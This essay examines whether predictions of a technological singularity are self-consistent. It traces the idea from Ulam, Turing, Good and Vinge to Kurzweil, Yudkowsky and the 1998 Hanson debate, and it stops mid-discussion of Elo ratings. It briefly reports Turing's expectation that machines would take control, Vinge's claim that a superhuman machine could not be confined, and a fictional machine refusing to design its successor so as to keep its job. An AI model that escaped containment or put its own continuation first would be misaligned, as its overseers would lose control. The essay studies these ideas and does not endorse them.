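# The Technological Singularity: Is the Prediction Self-Consistent, and Who Bears the Burden of Proof?

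## What the singularity claims say and where they came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future transition, usually brought about by machines more intelligent than people, after which the old patterns of history no longer hold. Most versions involve a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many also involve an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. The idea developed between 1951 and 2005, and the people who developed it did not all mean the same thing by it.

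### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" came into the subject through Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computers. Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. This progress and these changes seemed to Ulam to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs "as we know them" could not go on.

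That is one sentence among pages of anecdote, and it claims little. Ulam mentions no machine more intelligent than a person, gives no date, and proposes no mechanism beyond acceleration itself. He wrote that progress "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity, which falls short of predicting one. He wrote that human affairs of the present kind would end, but not that nobody can know what comes afterwards. The words are Ulam's own, without quotation marks, so nobody can tell how much of the thought was von Neumann's. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft "in haste", which is some reason not to rely on the exact phrasing, though he had time to correct it. Ulam remembered von Neumann's forecasts as amazingly accurate about the events leading to the Second World War but wrong about the calamity he thought extremely likely to follow it.

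Alan Turing had discussed machines overtaking people seven years before the memoir appeared. On 15 May 1951 he gave a talk called "Can Digital Computers Think?" on the BBC's Third Programme, a highbrow radio service. According to Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, a typical broadcast there reached perhaps 90,000 listeners. Turing spent most of his twenty minutes defending the view that a suitably programmed digital computer could behave like a brain. But he also said that a machine that can think might think more intelligently than people do, a danger he called "remote but not astronomically remote". In another talk of about the same year, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to outstrip human powers. The machines would sharpen their wits by talking to one another,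 and people should expect them to take control at some stage. The one review of the broadcast that Jones found, by Martin Armstrong in *The Listener*, did not address the forecast and complained that talk of machines thinking misused words.

Turing's machines learn from each other, but in these passages they do not design their successors. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied that step. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could set a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The version that later writers cite came six years afterwards. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". His argument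 in outline:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than any person can. If people designed it, it can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same in its turn, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

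Good left the second sentence of step 3 unstated, and the philosopher David Chalmers later wrote it out in *The Singularity* (2010). Everything up to that point comes close to following from the definition. Step 4 also requires that a machine able to build its successor actually does so, and that the improvements don't dwindle from one generation to the next. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but offered no separate argument about the size of the improvements.

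Good did answer two objections. The first came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good thought this overlooked the intelligence explosion, because engineers who could build a machine of ordinary intelligence could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. The doubling is a guess, and Good called his conclusions "primarily the opinions of the writer". One of them was that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", but he did not elaborate. He also wrote that the machine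 would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People often omit that condition when they quote him.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, connected Ulam's word "singularity" with Good's machine. He remembered first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, and in January 1983 he published a short piece on it in the magazine *Omni*. The SF Dictionary's entry *Singularity* reproduces his recollection and the key passage from the piece. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass "far beyond our understanding". He drew part of his evidence from writing science fiction, where a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to include a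 nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Ten years later, Vinge gave the idea its standard statement at a NASA symposium. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential, whichever route produced it. Without it, he thought, accelerating technology would bring a glut of riches that people never properly absorbed. He took von Neumann to have been thinking of ordinary progress. He complained that Good had seen the runaway without pursuing its consequences, since such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also wrote that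 von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", but Ulam's paraphrase cannot establish that von Neumann used the word.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a general readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, and he based it on a different argument. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technology as a whole improves exponentially over the long run. He contrasted this "historical exponential view" with the "intuitive linear view" that most people hold. His account has six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and finally a universe that "wakes up". Kurzweil treated the singularity as part of a trend that began long before computers, and he predicted a date for it. He extended that trend past the point where, in Vinge's account, science fiction writers had met an "opaque wall".

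### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was irritated that three schools of thought about the singularity were being mixed together. In a 2007 essay for the institute, he separated them and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim that goes well beyond it.

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, holds that people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. This is too little, because technological change feeds on itself. The strong form of the claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can use them to predict when new inventions will arrive. Someone could accept all of this without accepting any other claim about the singularity. For example, a chip engineer might expect processing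 power to keep doubling on schedule for fifty years, with humans doing all the design work and no machine ever matching them. She would find the future, if anything, unusually easy to forecast.

Vinge's school, the event horizon, holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict what a superhuman intelligence would do without being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. To know where it would move, a person would have to play at its level. Someone could hold this view without expecting accelerating change or an intelligence explosion. For example, a biologist might expect research to progress slowly and unevenly until it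 produces a few people far more intelligent than anyone now alive, who then fail to raise intelligence any further. The rest of humanity still could not predict what those few would do next.

Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. In their view, intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Yudkowsky compared the strong form of this claim to a nuclear chain reaction, where the outcome depends on whether each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to 0.9 of another, a single one yields 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, for a total of ten, and then the process dies out. At 1.1, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until something outside the loop stops it, such as the laws of physics. A person could believe in this loop and reject both of the other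 schools. They might think that technology in general has slowed down since the 1970s, and that the outcome is broadly foreseeable, for instance because they expect the machine to keep whatever goal its makers gave it.

Yudkowsky thought that the three core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example was a forecaster who extrapolates Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. The forecaster is trying to predict what a superhuman mind will do, which the strong event horizon claim rules out. He also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after the designers start thinking at the speed of transistors, which contradicts the strong explosion claim. Evidence for one school may therefore count against another, and refuting one does not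 necessarily refute the others.

The confusion continued after Yudkowsky's essay. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and also described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Under Yudkowsky's classification, that is a claim about accelerating change and does not commit Altman to an event horizon or an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky wrongly credited Vinge with coining the word. Ulam had used it in print 25 years before Vinge, for something closer to accelerating change.

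Chalmers sorted the uses of "singularity" differently, by how much they claim. In a loose sense, the word covers any ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it means that speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers considered the core sense to be a moderate one, which is Good's recursive process, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He also suggested counting a system as superintelligent if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

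He also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster computers design still faster ones in ever less time. Either could happen without the other. Vinge had made a related point by asking whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. More recent writers classify intelligence explosions by which parts of the work AI has taken over. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes one in which AI improves only software, one in which it also improves chip designs, and one in which it improves chip production as well.

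### The borrowed words

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being defined or stops behaving regularly. The function 1/x has one at zero, because its values grow without limit as x shrinks towards zero and it has no value at zero itself. A function can also have a singularity without becoming infinite. The absolute value function, which gives the size of a number regardless of its sign, is defined at zero, but its graph has a corner there and so has no slope at that point. Vinge (2005) explained in slides for a talk that he chose the word in this sense, to mean a place where some regularity is lost and not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite. Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" is a technical term for a much wilder case, in which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value within any distance of the point, however small. A mathematician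 would have recognized the technical meaning, but one sentence is too little to show that Ulam intended it.

Physicists use the word "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give an infinite density. The Long Now Foundation quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote that scientific laws and "our ability to predict the future" fail at that point. The singularity is distinct from the event horizon, the boundary around the black hole from beyond which no signal returns. In a large black hole, the horizon is very far from the centre. Physicists can calculate a good deal about the region just inside the horizon, even though nobody outside can ever see it.

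Writers on the technological singularity often treat a horizon, which blocks observation, and a singularity, where theory fails, as the same thing. But people routinely forecast the near future without being able to observe it, so the singularity would be a barrier to forecasting only if forecasters' models failed there. Here, a prediction horizon is a point in time beyond which a forecaster's methods no longer give useful forecasts, whatever the reason.

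Vinge himself wavered on how completely prediction would fail. In a remark that Elon University reproduces, he said he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In the 2005 slides, what lies beyond is only "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". If the stronger version is right, it is not obvious how anyone can consistently predict the transition and also describe it as the end of the human era. People also dispute whether proponents must show that Good's loop will run or critics must say which of his steps fails. Some critics think they may dismiss the idea without answering the argument, because people have been discussing it since 1951 and the twentieth century ended without Good's machine.

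## Whether one can consistently predict that prediction will fail

Vinge predicted that prediction would fail after the singularity, and whether he contradicted himself depends on which of his two versions of this claim one takes. The strong unpredictability claim is that nobody can know anything in advance about the world after the singularity. The weak unpredictability claim is that progress after the singularity will be much harder to understand in advance than past progress was.

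### Vinge's argument for the wall

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the original version of his NASA paper, did not set out his reasoning in steps. Put together from several paragraphs, it runs roughly like this:

1. Technology will soon produce greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.
2. When such intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster. Part of it will consist of creating still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale.
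3. The resulting world will differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals.
4. The models that people use to think about the future come from the human past.
5. So people must discard those models at the transition, and they face "an opaque wall across the future".

In a separate argument for step 2, Vinge wrote that natural selection tests a design by producing the animal and letting it live or die, so the world "acts as its own simulator". Humans can simulate what-ifs in their heads, which he thought lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that run the simulations even faster would bring another jump of the same kind.

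Vinge left step 4 unstated. As in 1983, his direct evidence for the wall came from science fiction writers, whose "most diligent extrapolations resulted in the unknowable". But a novelist writing about the future needs characters whose motives readers can follow, a plot, and some idea of what people eat and quarrel about. Someone who can't write a convincing scene set in 2100 may still have good reasons to think the population will be larger or smaller than today's.

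The move from step 3 to step 5 is the weakest part of the argument. A radical difference between two periods does not make every model of the earlier one fail in the later one. Humans differ radically from beetles, but the same physics describes how both fall. People who discard a model can also look for a better one. Vinge wrote in the NASA paper that "our models" must be discarded, but the version published in *Whole Earth Review* later in 1993 has "our old models". The added word is weak evidence that he changed his mind, but the argument supports at most the claim about old models, since nothing in it rules out new ones.

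### Why there is no liar paradox

Some predictions that prediction will fail have the same fault as the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false," which is false if it is true and true if it is false. If someone predicts that no prediction ever comes true, that prediction can't come true without refuting itself.

Vinge's claim is different because it concerns what people before a certain date can know. Suppose a machine fills a box at random and seals it, and an inspector has watched the box ever since. She can tell the people in the room that none of them knows what is inside, and she doesn't need to know the contents herself, because her claim is about them and their evidence. In the same way, a claim about the limits of present knowledge is not a claim about the later world.

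A prediction about something unpredictable can still turn out right. If one person forecasts that more than ten billion people will be alive in 2100 and another forecasts ten billion or fewer, one of them will be right. If the matter is unpredictable, that person will be right by luck.

Weather forecasters can predict without contradiction when their own forecasts will fail. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error is 128 times its initial size. After *t* days the error has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/2). Since 128 is 2^7, the forecast becomes useless when *t*/2 = 7, which is on day 14. The forecaster can state this limit today without knowing whether it will rain on day 15.

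She can also work out how much further ahead she could forecast with better instruments. If she halves the initial error, it can grow by a factor of 256 before the forecast is useless, and the horizon moves to day 16. A forecast for day 30 would need an initial error 256 times smaller than the one she has now.

### What a horizon rests on

The figure of 14 days comes from a model of error growth. The forecaster needs a quantity whose error she can measure, a rate at which the error grows, and a threshold beyond which the forecast is useless. Without all three, she could not explain why the horizon is 14 days rather than 5 or 50.

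She also relies on knowledge of the later atmosphere. When she says that today's forecast for day 20 is worthless, she assumes that the air will keep moving much as it does now, so errors will keep growing. If all the winds dropped on day 10 and never returned, day 20 might be easy to forecast. So even in this harmless case, the claim that the details of a later time can't be predicted rests on some general knowledge of that time.

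Vinge gives no model of error growth and names no quantity, rate or threshold. The closest he comes is the claim that progress will speed up, which can be used to estimate a forecasting horizon. Suppose that technology forecasts stay useful over as much change as the world now goes through in 20 years, and that progress becomes 100 times faster at the singularity. The world would then go through that much change in 73 days. A forecast made one year before the singularity would use up one of its 20 years' worth of change by the time the singularity arrived, and the remaining 19 would keep it useful for about 69 days afterward.

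That would be a severe limit, and planners would have reason to worry about it. But the limit does not fall at the singularity, and predictions beyond it would be no worse than today's predictions about the world more than twenty years ahead. The calculation also needs the speed of progress after the transition as an input, so anyone who holds that nothing about that period is knowable cannot use it.

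In 1998, replying to critics, Vinge described the horizon as the point at which a simple model stops working and people need a more complicated description. This is a modest claim, because if such a description exists, people may be able to find it, and how far ahead they can predict will depend on which model they use.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed mathematical models of the singularity in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) and found a "dearth of models of future predictability". He thought data on past growth could probably neither support nor dispute a prediction horizon. The shortage of models did not surprise him, because experts are usually bad at long-term forecasting even without a singularity.

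Sandberg's last remark raises a difficulty for Vinge, because if forecasters have never been able to see far ahead, a future they cannot see is nothing new. In July 1998, on the Extropians email list, a forum for people enthusiastic about radical technology, one subscriber described the singularity as a prediction horizon. Another replied that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and that people in 1898 could not predict 1998.

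Lorrey (1998) concluded in a later post to the list that the singularity is simply the limit of each person's vision, and that it recedes as people advance, so nobody will ever reach it. Alexander Chislenko, an AI theorist, similarly preferred the phrase "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer. He suggested that for most people the singularity had already arrived, since they had no working model of what was changing the world around them.

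A prediction horizon that moves with the observer creates no paradox, but it is not an event and has no arrival date. Vinge, however, would have been surprised if the Singularity had come before 2005 or after 2030. So he needs a reason why foresight should get worse at one particular time, and his reason is that superhuman minds will then be in control.

### Where the inconsistency lies

That reason is itself a set of statements about the later world. To argue for the wall, Vinge needs at least these three:

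- Superhuman intelligence exists after the transition.
- It drives events.
- Progress is much faster than before.

If the strong unpredictability claim is true, nobody can know any of the grounds for it in advance, so anyone who accepts the claim has to give up the reasons for accepting it.

The argument shows that nobody can come to know the strong claim through Vinge's reasoning. The claim could still be true, because the later world might be wholly unknowable for some reason that nobody has thought of.

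The strong claim can't be saved by assuming that people know the three statements, deriving that they know nothing about the later world, and keeping only that result. If people knew the three statements, and the strong claim followed from them, then the strong claim would be true and people would not know the three statements after all. This contradiction shows that people don't know those three things, but it doesn't show that they know nothing else. Vinge would therefore have to give up his forecast of superhuman intelligence, and he still would not have shown that the later world is unknowable.

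The three statements also can't describe only the moment of transition, because the argument depends on the machines lasting. If the first superhuman machine broke down after an hour and nobody could build another, the following decades would be about as predictable as any others.

Vinge did not write as if he held the strong claim, which would have left him no basis for guessing about the world after the Singularity. His 1993 paper makes many such guesses, though all of them may be wrong. He expected "extremely high-bandwidth networking" and minds that communicate far faster than speech or writing allows. Pieces of a self might merge or divide. Automation of merely human ability would still have plenty of uses, and "certain notions of ethics" would apply. He argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined, and that competition would favour machines without strict built-in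 rules. He thought the best guesses about the later world would come from considering minds that are better than human ones, not just faster.

The prediction is consistent if only the details are said to be unpredictable. People may know that superhuman minds will exist, that they will drive events and that change will be fast, without being able to say what those minds will build or how they will organise themselves. Similarly, a weather forecaster can't say whether it will rain in Moscow on a given day next January, but she knows that January there will be colder than July.

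Limiting the claim in this way has consequences that Vinge's followers did not always accept. Anyone who accepts a few general facts about the later world must also accept whatever follows from them. If superhuman minds exist and drive events, people can ask what those minds would need and what they would compete over. People would have to investigate how informative the answers are, and could no longer dismiss the questions in advance by calling the later world "unknowable".

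### The exchange of 1998

The dispute over unknowability peaked when the economist Robin Hanson organised a public discussion of Vinge's idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explained that conversations about the singularity covered so many topics that they rarely examined any one point for long. He therefore invited 34 people to comment specifically on Vinge's version. Thirteen did so, and Vinge answered them. Hanson also invited I. J. Good, who was not among the thirteen. An open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Chislenko announced the results that November and quoted a description of the singularity as "a black hole in the Extropian worldview", with nobody able to shed any light on what lay on the far side.

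The philosopher Nick Bostrom began by separating three things that people called the singularity, in a comment that More and Vita-More later reprinted:

- *Verticality* is a point in time at which technology develops extremely fast.
- *Superintelligence* is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- *Unpredictability* is a point beyond which people can predict nothing, "except maybe what we can deduce directly from physics".

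Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three belonged to the definition. If the first two came true and the third did not, either there was no singularity or Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom called the choice between these descriptions a purely verbal question, but thought it worth settling so that people would not talk past each other. He regretted that some people had included unpredictability in the definition, because doing so created a "mental block".

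His exception for physics does not remove the inconsistency. Physics may imply that nobody in the later world will send a signal faster than light, but it does not imply that superhuman machines will exist or be in charge. The exception would have to cover those claims too.

Bostrom's main objection was practical. If people became convinced that they could not predict the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate how their actions would affect that world. For example, someone might think that a careful laboratory is more likely than a careless one to produce a tolerable world if it builds the first superintelligence. That is already a forecast about the world after the singularity, and if no such forecast is any good, there is no reason to prefer the careful laboratory.

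Perhaps nobody can steer, and an unwelcome consequence does not make a claim false. But the objection works well against Vinge, who thought that people could steer. In 1993 he compared the singularity to an avalanche and wrote that "we are the initiators", free to set initial conditions that would make things less hostile than otherwise. He added that it might not be clear what the right nudge was, which is the weak claim again. The objection applies more strongly to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of the thirteen. He wrote that he could not model the singularity, yet he was sure enough of its moral value to put it ahead of humanity's. Vinge was drawn to this view, but noticed that many successful ideologies had called their goal both good and inevitable, whether or not their claims were true.

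In the July discussion, Leitl (1998) told Hanson that it was dangerous to assume that anyone could make useful forecasts across decades of dramatic growth, because the assumption gave people the illusion that they could plan sensibly. This is a fair warning about overconfidence, but it is not a reason to stop forecasting, since anyone who avoids a plan because it is dangerous is also relying on a view of where it leads.

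Michael Nielsen, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, asked what "unknowable" meant and took it to mean unpredictable. He argued that people can predict something without being certain about it, as long as they don't assign equal probabilities to the possible futures. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely.

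This definition is hard for the strong claim to meet. A forecaster who knew nothing would have to treat every possibility as equally likely, which cannot be done consistently. If she divides the future into human extinction and human survival, extinction gets a probability of one half. If she then divides survival into humans remaining in charge and humans living as dependants, and treats the three cases equally, extinction gets one third. A defender of the strong claim could refuse to give any probabilities, but would then have no basis for decisions and would again face Bostrom's objection.

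Nielsen's own examples of what people can know about the world after the singularity came mostly from physics and computer science. Relativity makes faster-than-light communication very unlikely, whatever anyone builds. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed, using only facts known since the 1920s, that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. So people can discover new limits on future technology without any new physics. Vinge recalled having suggested, perhaps through a character in a story, that after the singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success. But he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain out of reach.

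These examples refute the claim that nobody can know anything, but they are weaker objections to Bostrom's version, which already makes an exception for what physics implies. Nielsen admitted that such limits were arguably not very interesting, and that he was unsure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions, which are what most people want to know about.

Other participants quoted Sandberg's complaint that too many discussions end with "But we cannot predict anything about the post singularity world!", much as religious believers end theirs with the will of God. He was attacking the "Transcension", a version of the singularity in which people become unknowable and almost divine. He listed the prediction horizon separately, as a date after which things become too strange for people to predict or understand much of what is going on. Damien Broderick, an Australian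 writer who had published a book on the singularity, thought that Vinge meant only a barrier to confident anticipation of future technologies. Under that reading, Sandberg's complaint applies more to Vinge's admirers than to Vinge.

Hanson still used it against Vinge. He rejected Vinge's comparison of humans facing posthumans with goldfish facing humans, and he denied that there was a sharp horizon. He thought people's vision of the future "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", though he accepted that new kinds of mind might make the future somewhat harder to foresee. He begged Vinge to disavow the words "opaque wall" and "completely unknowable", which he said had stopped many intelligent people from thinking past a certain point. Hanson argued that Vinge could not really believe those words, because Vinge admitted that he liked to think about what came afterwards.

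A wall and a fog are harder to tell apart than this suggests. Suppose that foresight will collapse on the day superhuman intelligence arrives, and that the day is equally likely to fall anywhere between the start of 2005 and the start of 2030. A forecaster in 1993 who assumes that no such intelligence will exist by the date she is forecasting has a 20 percent chance of being wrong for the start of 2010 and a 60 percent chance for the start of 2020. Her confidence should fade gradually with distance even though the wall is sharp. Since a wall would look like fog to her, how the future looks cannot show which of the two is there. Vinge needs a separate reason for expecting the collapse.

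### What Vinge kept

In his replies, Vinge gradually conceded most of the critics' argument. He noted with interest that they were attacking unknowability, whereas the objection he usually met was to the possibility of human-level machines. He wrote that he was claiming, "at the very least", that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable, and he found this "mild form of the claim" very credible. He had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind of human level can understand higher ones in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but a more level-headed view had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human intellect, but have extraordinarily good intuition.

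He then reduced his position to two points:

1. If technology keeps advancing for another few years, people may plausibly create superhuman intelligence.
2. Progress would then take forms that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

He did not agree to rebuke his fans, but he said that speculating about superhumans was fun, and that it would be a matter of life and death if the transition were slow enough for people to influence it. He attached to his replies a 1996 scenario of a worldwide network of minds that merge and separate, which he called "one possible flavor of unknowability", with a smiley. He also warned that his conjectures and scenarios were not consistent with one another. That kind of inconsistency is harmless. A list of possible election results has it too, because only one of them can happen.

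The two points do not contradict each other. A person can know that superhuman intelligence is coming and also know that its products will be hard to understand. But the wording has shifted from prediction to understanding, and either is possible without the other. Sailors used tide tables long before Newton explained the tides, and meteorologists understand the physics of the air well but cannot forecast the weather a month ahead. Bostrom had similarly written in his comment that people might be unable to grasp what life in the later world would feel like and still predict much of how its inhabitants would behave. So even if Vinge's second point is true, it does not follow that forecasts will fail.

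Hanson was satisfied on this point by 7 September, the day after the open discussion began. He wrote that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", although Vinge still liked the word for some reason, and that it was hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". They still disagreed about timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that their descendants might become superhuman and very hard to imagine if they kept improving their technology for another billion years. Vinge expected this within decades, and expected the world to change beyond imagining a few years later. Hanson wanted an analysis to support this, but could find only the comparison between natural selection, human thought and faster machines.

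He took that comparison to mean that progress speeds up when the processors behind it do. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over most of the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. These objections count against a simple link between processor speed and the rate of progress. They count less against Vinge's argument, which requires machines more intelligent than people, and the twentieth century had none.

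On 16 September, Vinge repeated his two points to the list and added that they left the form of the later world "not at all specified or restricted". He also ranked some scenarios by likelihood. He put a very fast takeoff first and no singularity second, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software systems. By Nielsen's definition he was making predictions, though mostly about the transition rather than what came after it.

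Hanson gave up the same day. In a message that Lorrey quoted, he wrote that he had wrongly assumed Vinge had a concept specific enough to focus a discussion. To Hanson, Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson added that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast these changes would come were not part of the concept, and that Vinge was not willing to elaborate on or defend them.

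This is a little unfair. Vinge had said he expected a kind of change that people would find harder to understand than earlier change, and he had given reasons, if only by analogy, for expecting it to be fast. But Hanson was right that the claim about understanding is very loose. Vinge did not say how much harder the later progress would be to understand, or how one would measure this. The baseline is also uncertain if people in 1898 had little idea what 1998 would be like.

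Scoring forecasts would make the comparison exact. Forecasters would give probabilities for a large set of yes-or-no questions, and each answer's score would be the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A forecaster who gives 90 percent to something that happens scores 0.01, while one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The prediction horizon is then the distance into the future at which forecasters, on average, do no better than 0.25. The weak claim becomes the prediction that this distance will shrink once superhuman machines are doing the research. How bold that prediction is depends on how much the distance is supposed to shrink, and Vinge gave no figure. His claim is therefore compatible with anything from a slight loss of foresight to an almost total one.

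Vinge did make his claim consistent by weakening it, but he mainly gave up the idea that nothing after the singularity can be predicted. The remaining claim is too vague to be of much use to a planner, and it gives nobody a reason to stop asking about the later world. His forecasts that superhuman intelligence would arrive by 2030 and that the world would change rapidly afterwards never depended on unknowability. They are substantive, consistent predictions about machines and the speed of progress, and people need the same kinds of reasons to believe them as to believe any other prediction.

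## What can be known in advance about a mind more capable than ours

Vinge's weaker claim, that later progress will be harder to understand, leaves open how much people could foresee about a superintelligence. The philosopher of science Karl Popper made an argument that seems to limit all such foresight, though he was not considering superhuman machines.

### Popper on knowledge that nobody has yet

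Popper published *The Poverty of Historicism* in 1957. "Historicism" was his word for theories that claim to predict the course of human history from its laws or trends, and one of his main targets was Marx. He had worked out the main arguments by 1935, but thought at first that they only showed historicism to be a poor method. In the preface, which the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes at length, he wrote that he could now refute it on strictly logical grounds:

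1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that makes predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicists are aiming at something impossible.

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the move to step 3 with Thomas Malthus, who used the science of his day to predict mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting population. A forecast can also give people the knowledge to prevent what it predicts. When Marx published his account of the flaws in capitalism, capitalists could read it and change how they did business. Similarly, a published warning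 that machines will take control might lead engineers to build different machines.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. Popper's informal reason for it was that people "cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that understanding would have been part of 1957's knowledge. Popper admitted that this was not a proof. He said he had a formal one, published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If he was right, a superintelligence could not foresee all its own discoveries either. But the result applies only to predictors predicting themselves. A teacher can often predict what a pupil will work out next, because the teacher already knows it. People trying to predict a superintelligence would not have that advantage, because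 they would know less than it does.

Popper's argument applies to every period in which knowledge grows, so unpredictability would not begin with the singularity. Faster discovery might make forecasts worse, but that would be a difference of degree.

The second consequence, more awkward for proponents, is that their own forecasts become hard to justify. Good's ultraintelligent machine required knowledge that nobody had in 1965. If nobody can predict new knowledge, it is hard to see how Good could know that engineers would ever acquire it. Kurzweil's forecasts are even harder to justify, because he gave dates.

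In the Mises Wire article *Popper and the Course of History*, a critic argues that step 2 rests on a trick of definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean things that people will know later but don't know now. By definition, nobody knows these things now, but that doesn't show that there will be any. The critic compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can answer a question they don't know the answer to. That is true of any such question, but it doesn't show that the exam contains one. The critic still expects many unforeseen discoveries, because there have been so many in the past.

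This seems right, and it means Popper's argument still supports the first consequence, but as an ordinary generalisation from history rather than as a matter of logic.

The critic mentions a different reply to the second consequence but does not pursue it. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one. They knew what the device would do, and Popper's contradiction arises only for someone who claims to know already how it will work. So a person can predict that machines will outthink people without being able to design such a machine. Popper left some room for this. He wrote that his argument rules out historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge influences the events, and that economists, for example, may still predict what will happen under stated conditions. The critic in Mises Wire also points out that people may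 know one important thing about the course of history without knowing all of it.

But describing a capability is no evidence that anyone will achieve it. Inventors have described perpetual motion machines in great detail. People who predicted aeroplanes had a better reason, since birds showed that something heavier than air could fly. Human brains similarly show that a physical object can think as well as a human, but not how much better an object could think or when anyone will build one. Popper's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust dates and detailed routes to superintelligence, but not to reject the forecast altogether.

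### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky, who illustrated the event horizon with Deep Blue, also explained that a weaker player can predict who will win without predicting the moves. He described himself as a very weak player who plays about two games a year. If he could say where Garry Kasparov would move in every position, he could make those moves himself and be at least as good as Kasparov. He can't, but he can predict with great confidence that Kasparov would beat him.

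Yudkowsky asked what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than some lesser grandmaster, whom he called Mr. G. When he predicts a single move, he can only guess the best move he himself can see, so he would make the same guess for either player. His belief that Kasparov is stronger instead affects his prediction of the final position, because he gives more probability to positions in which Kasparov has won.

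Chess federations put numbers on such beliefs with the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

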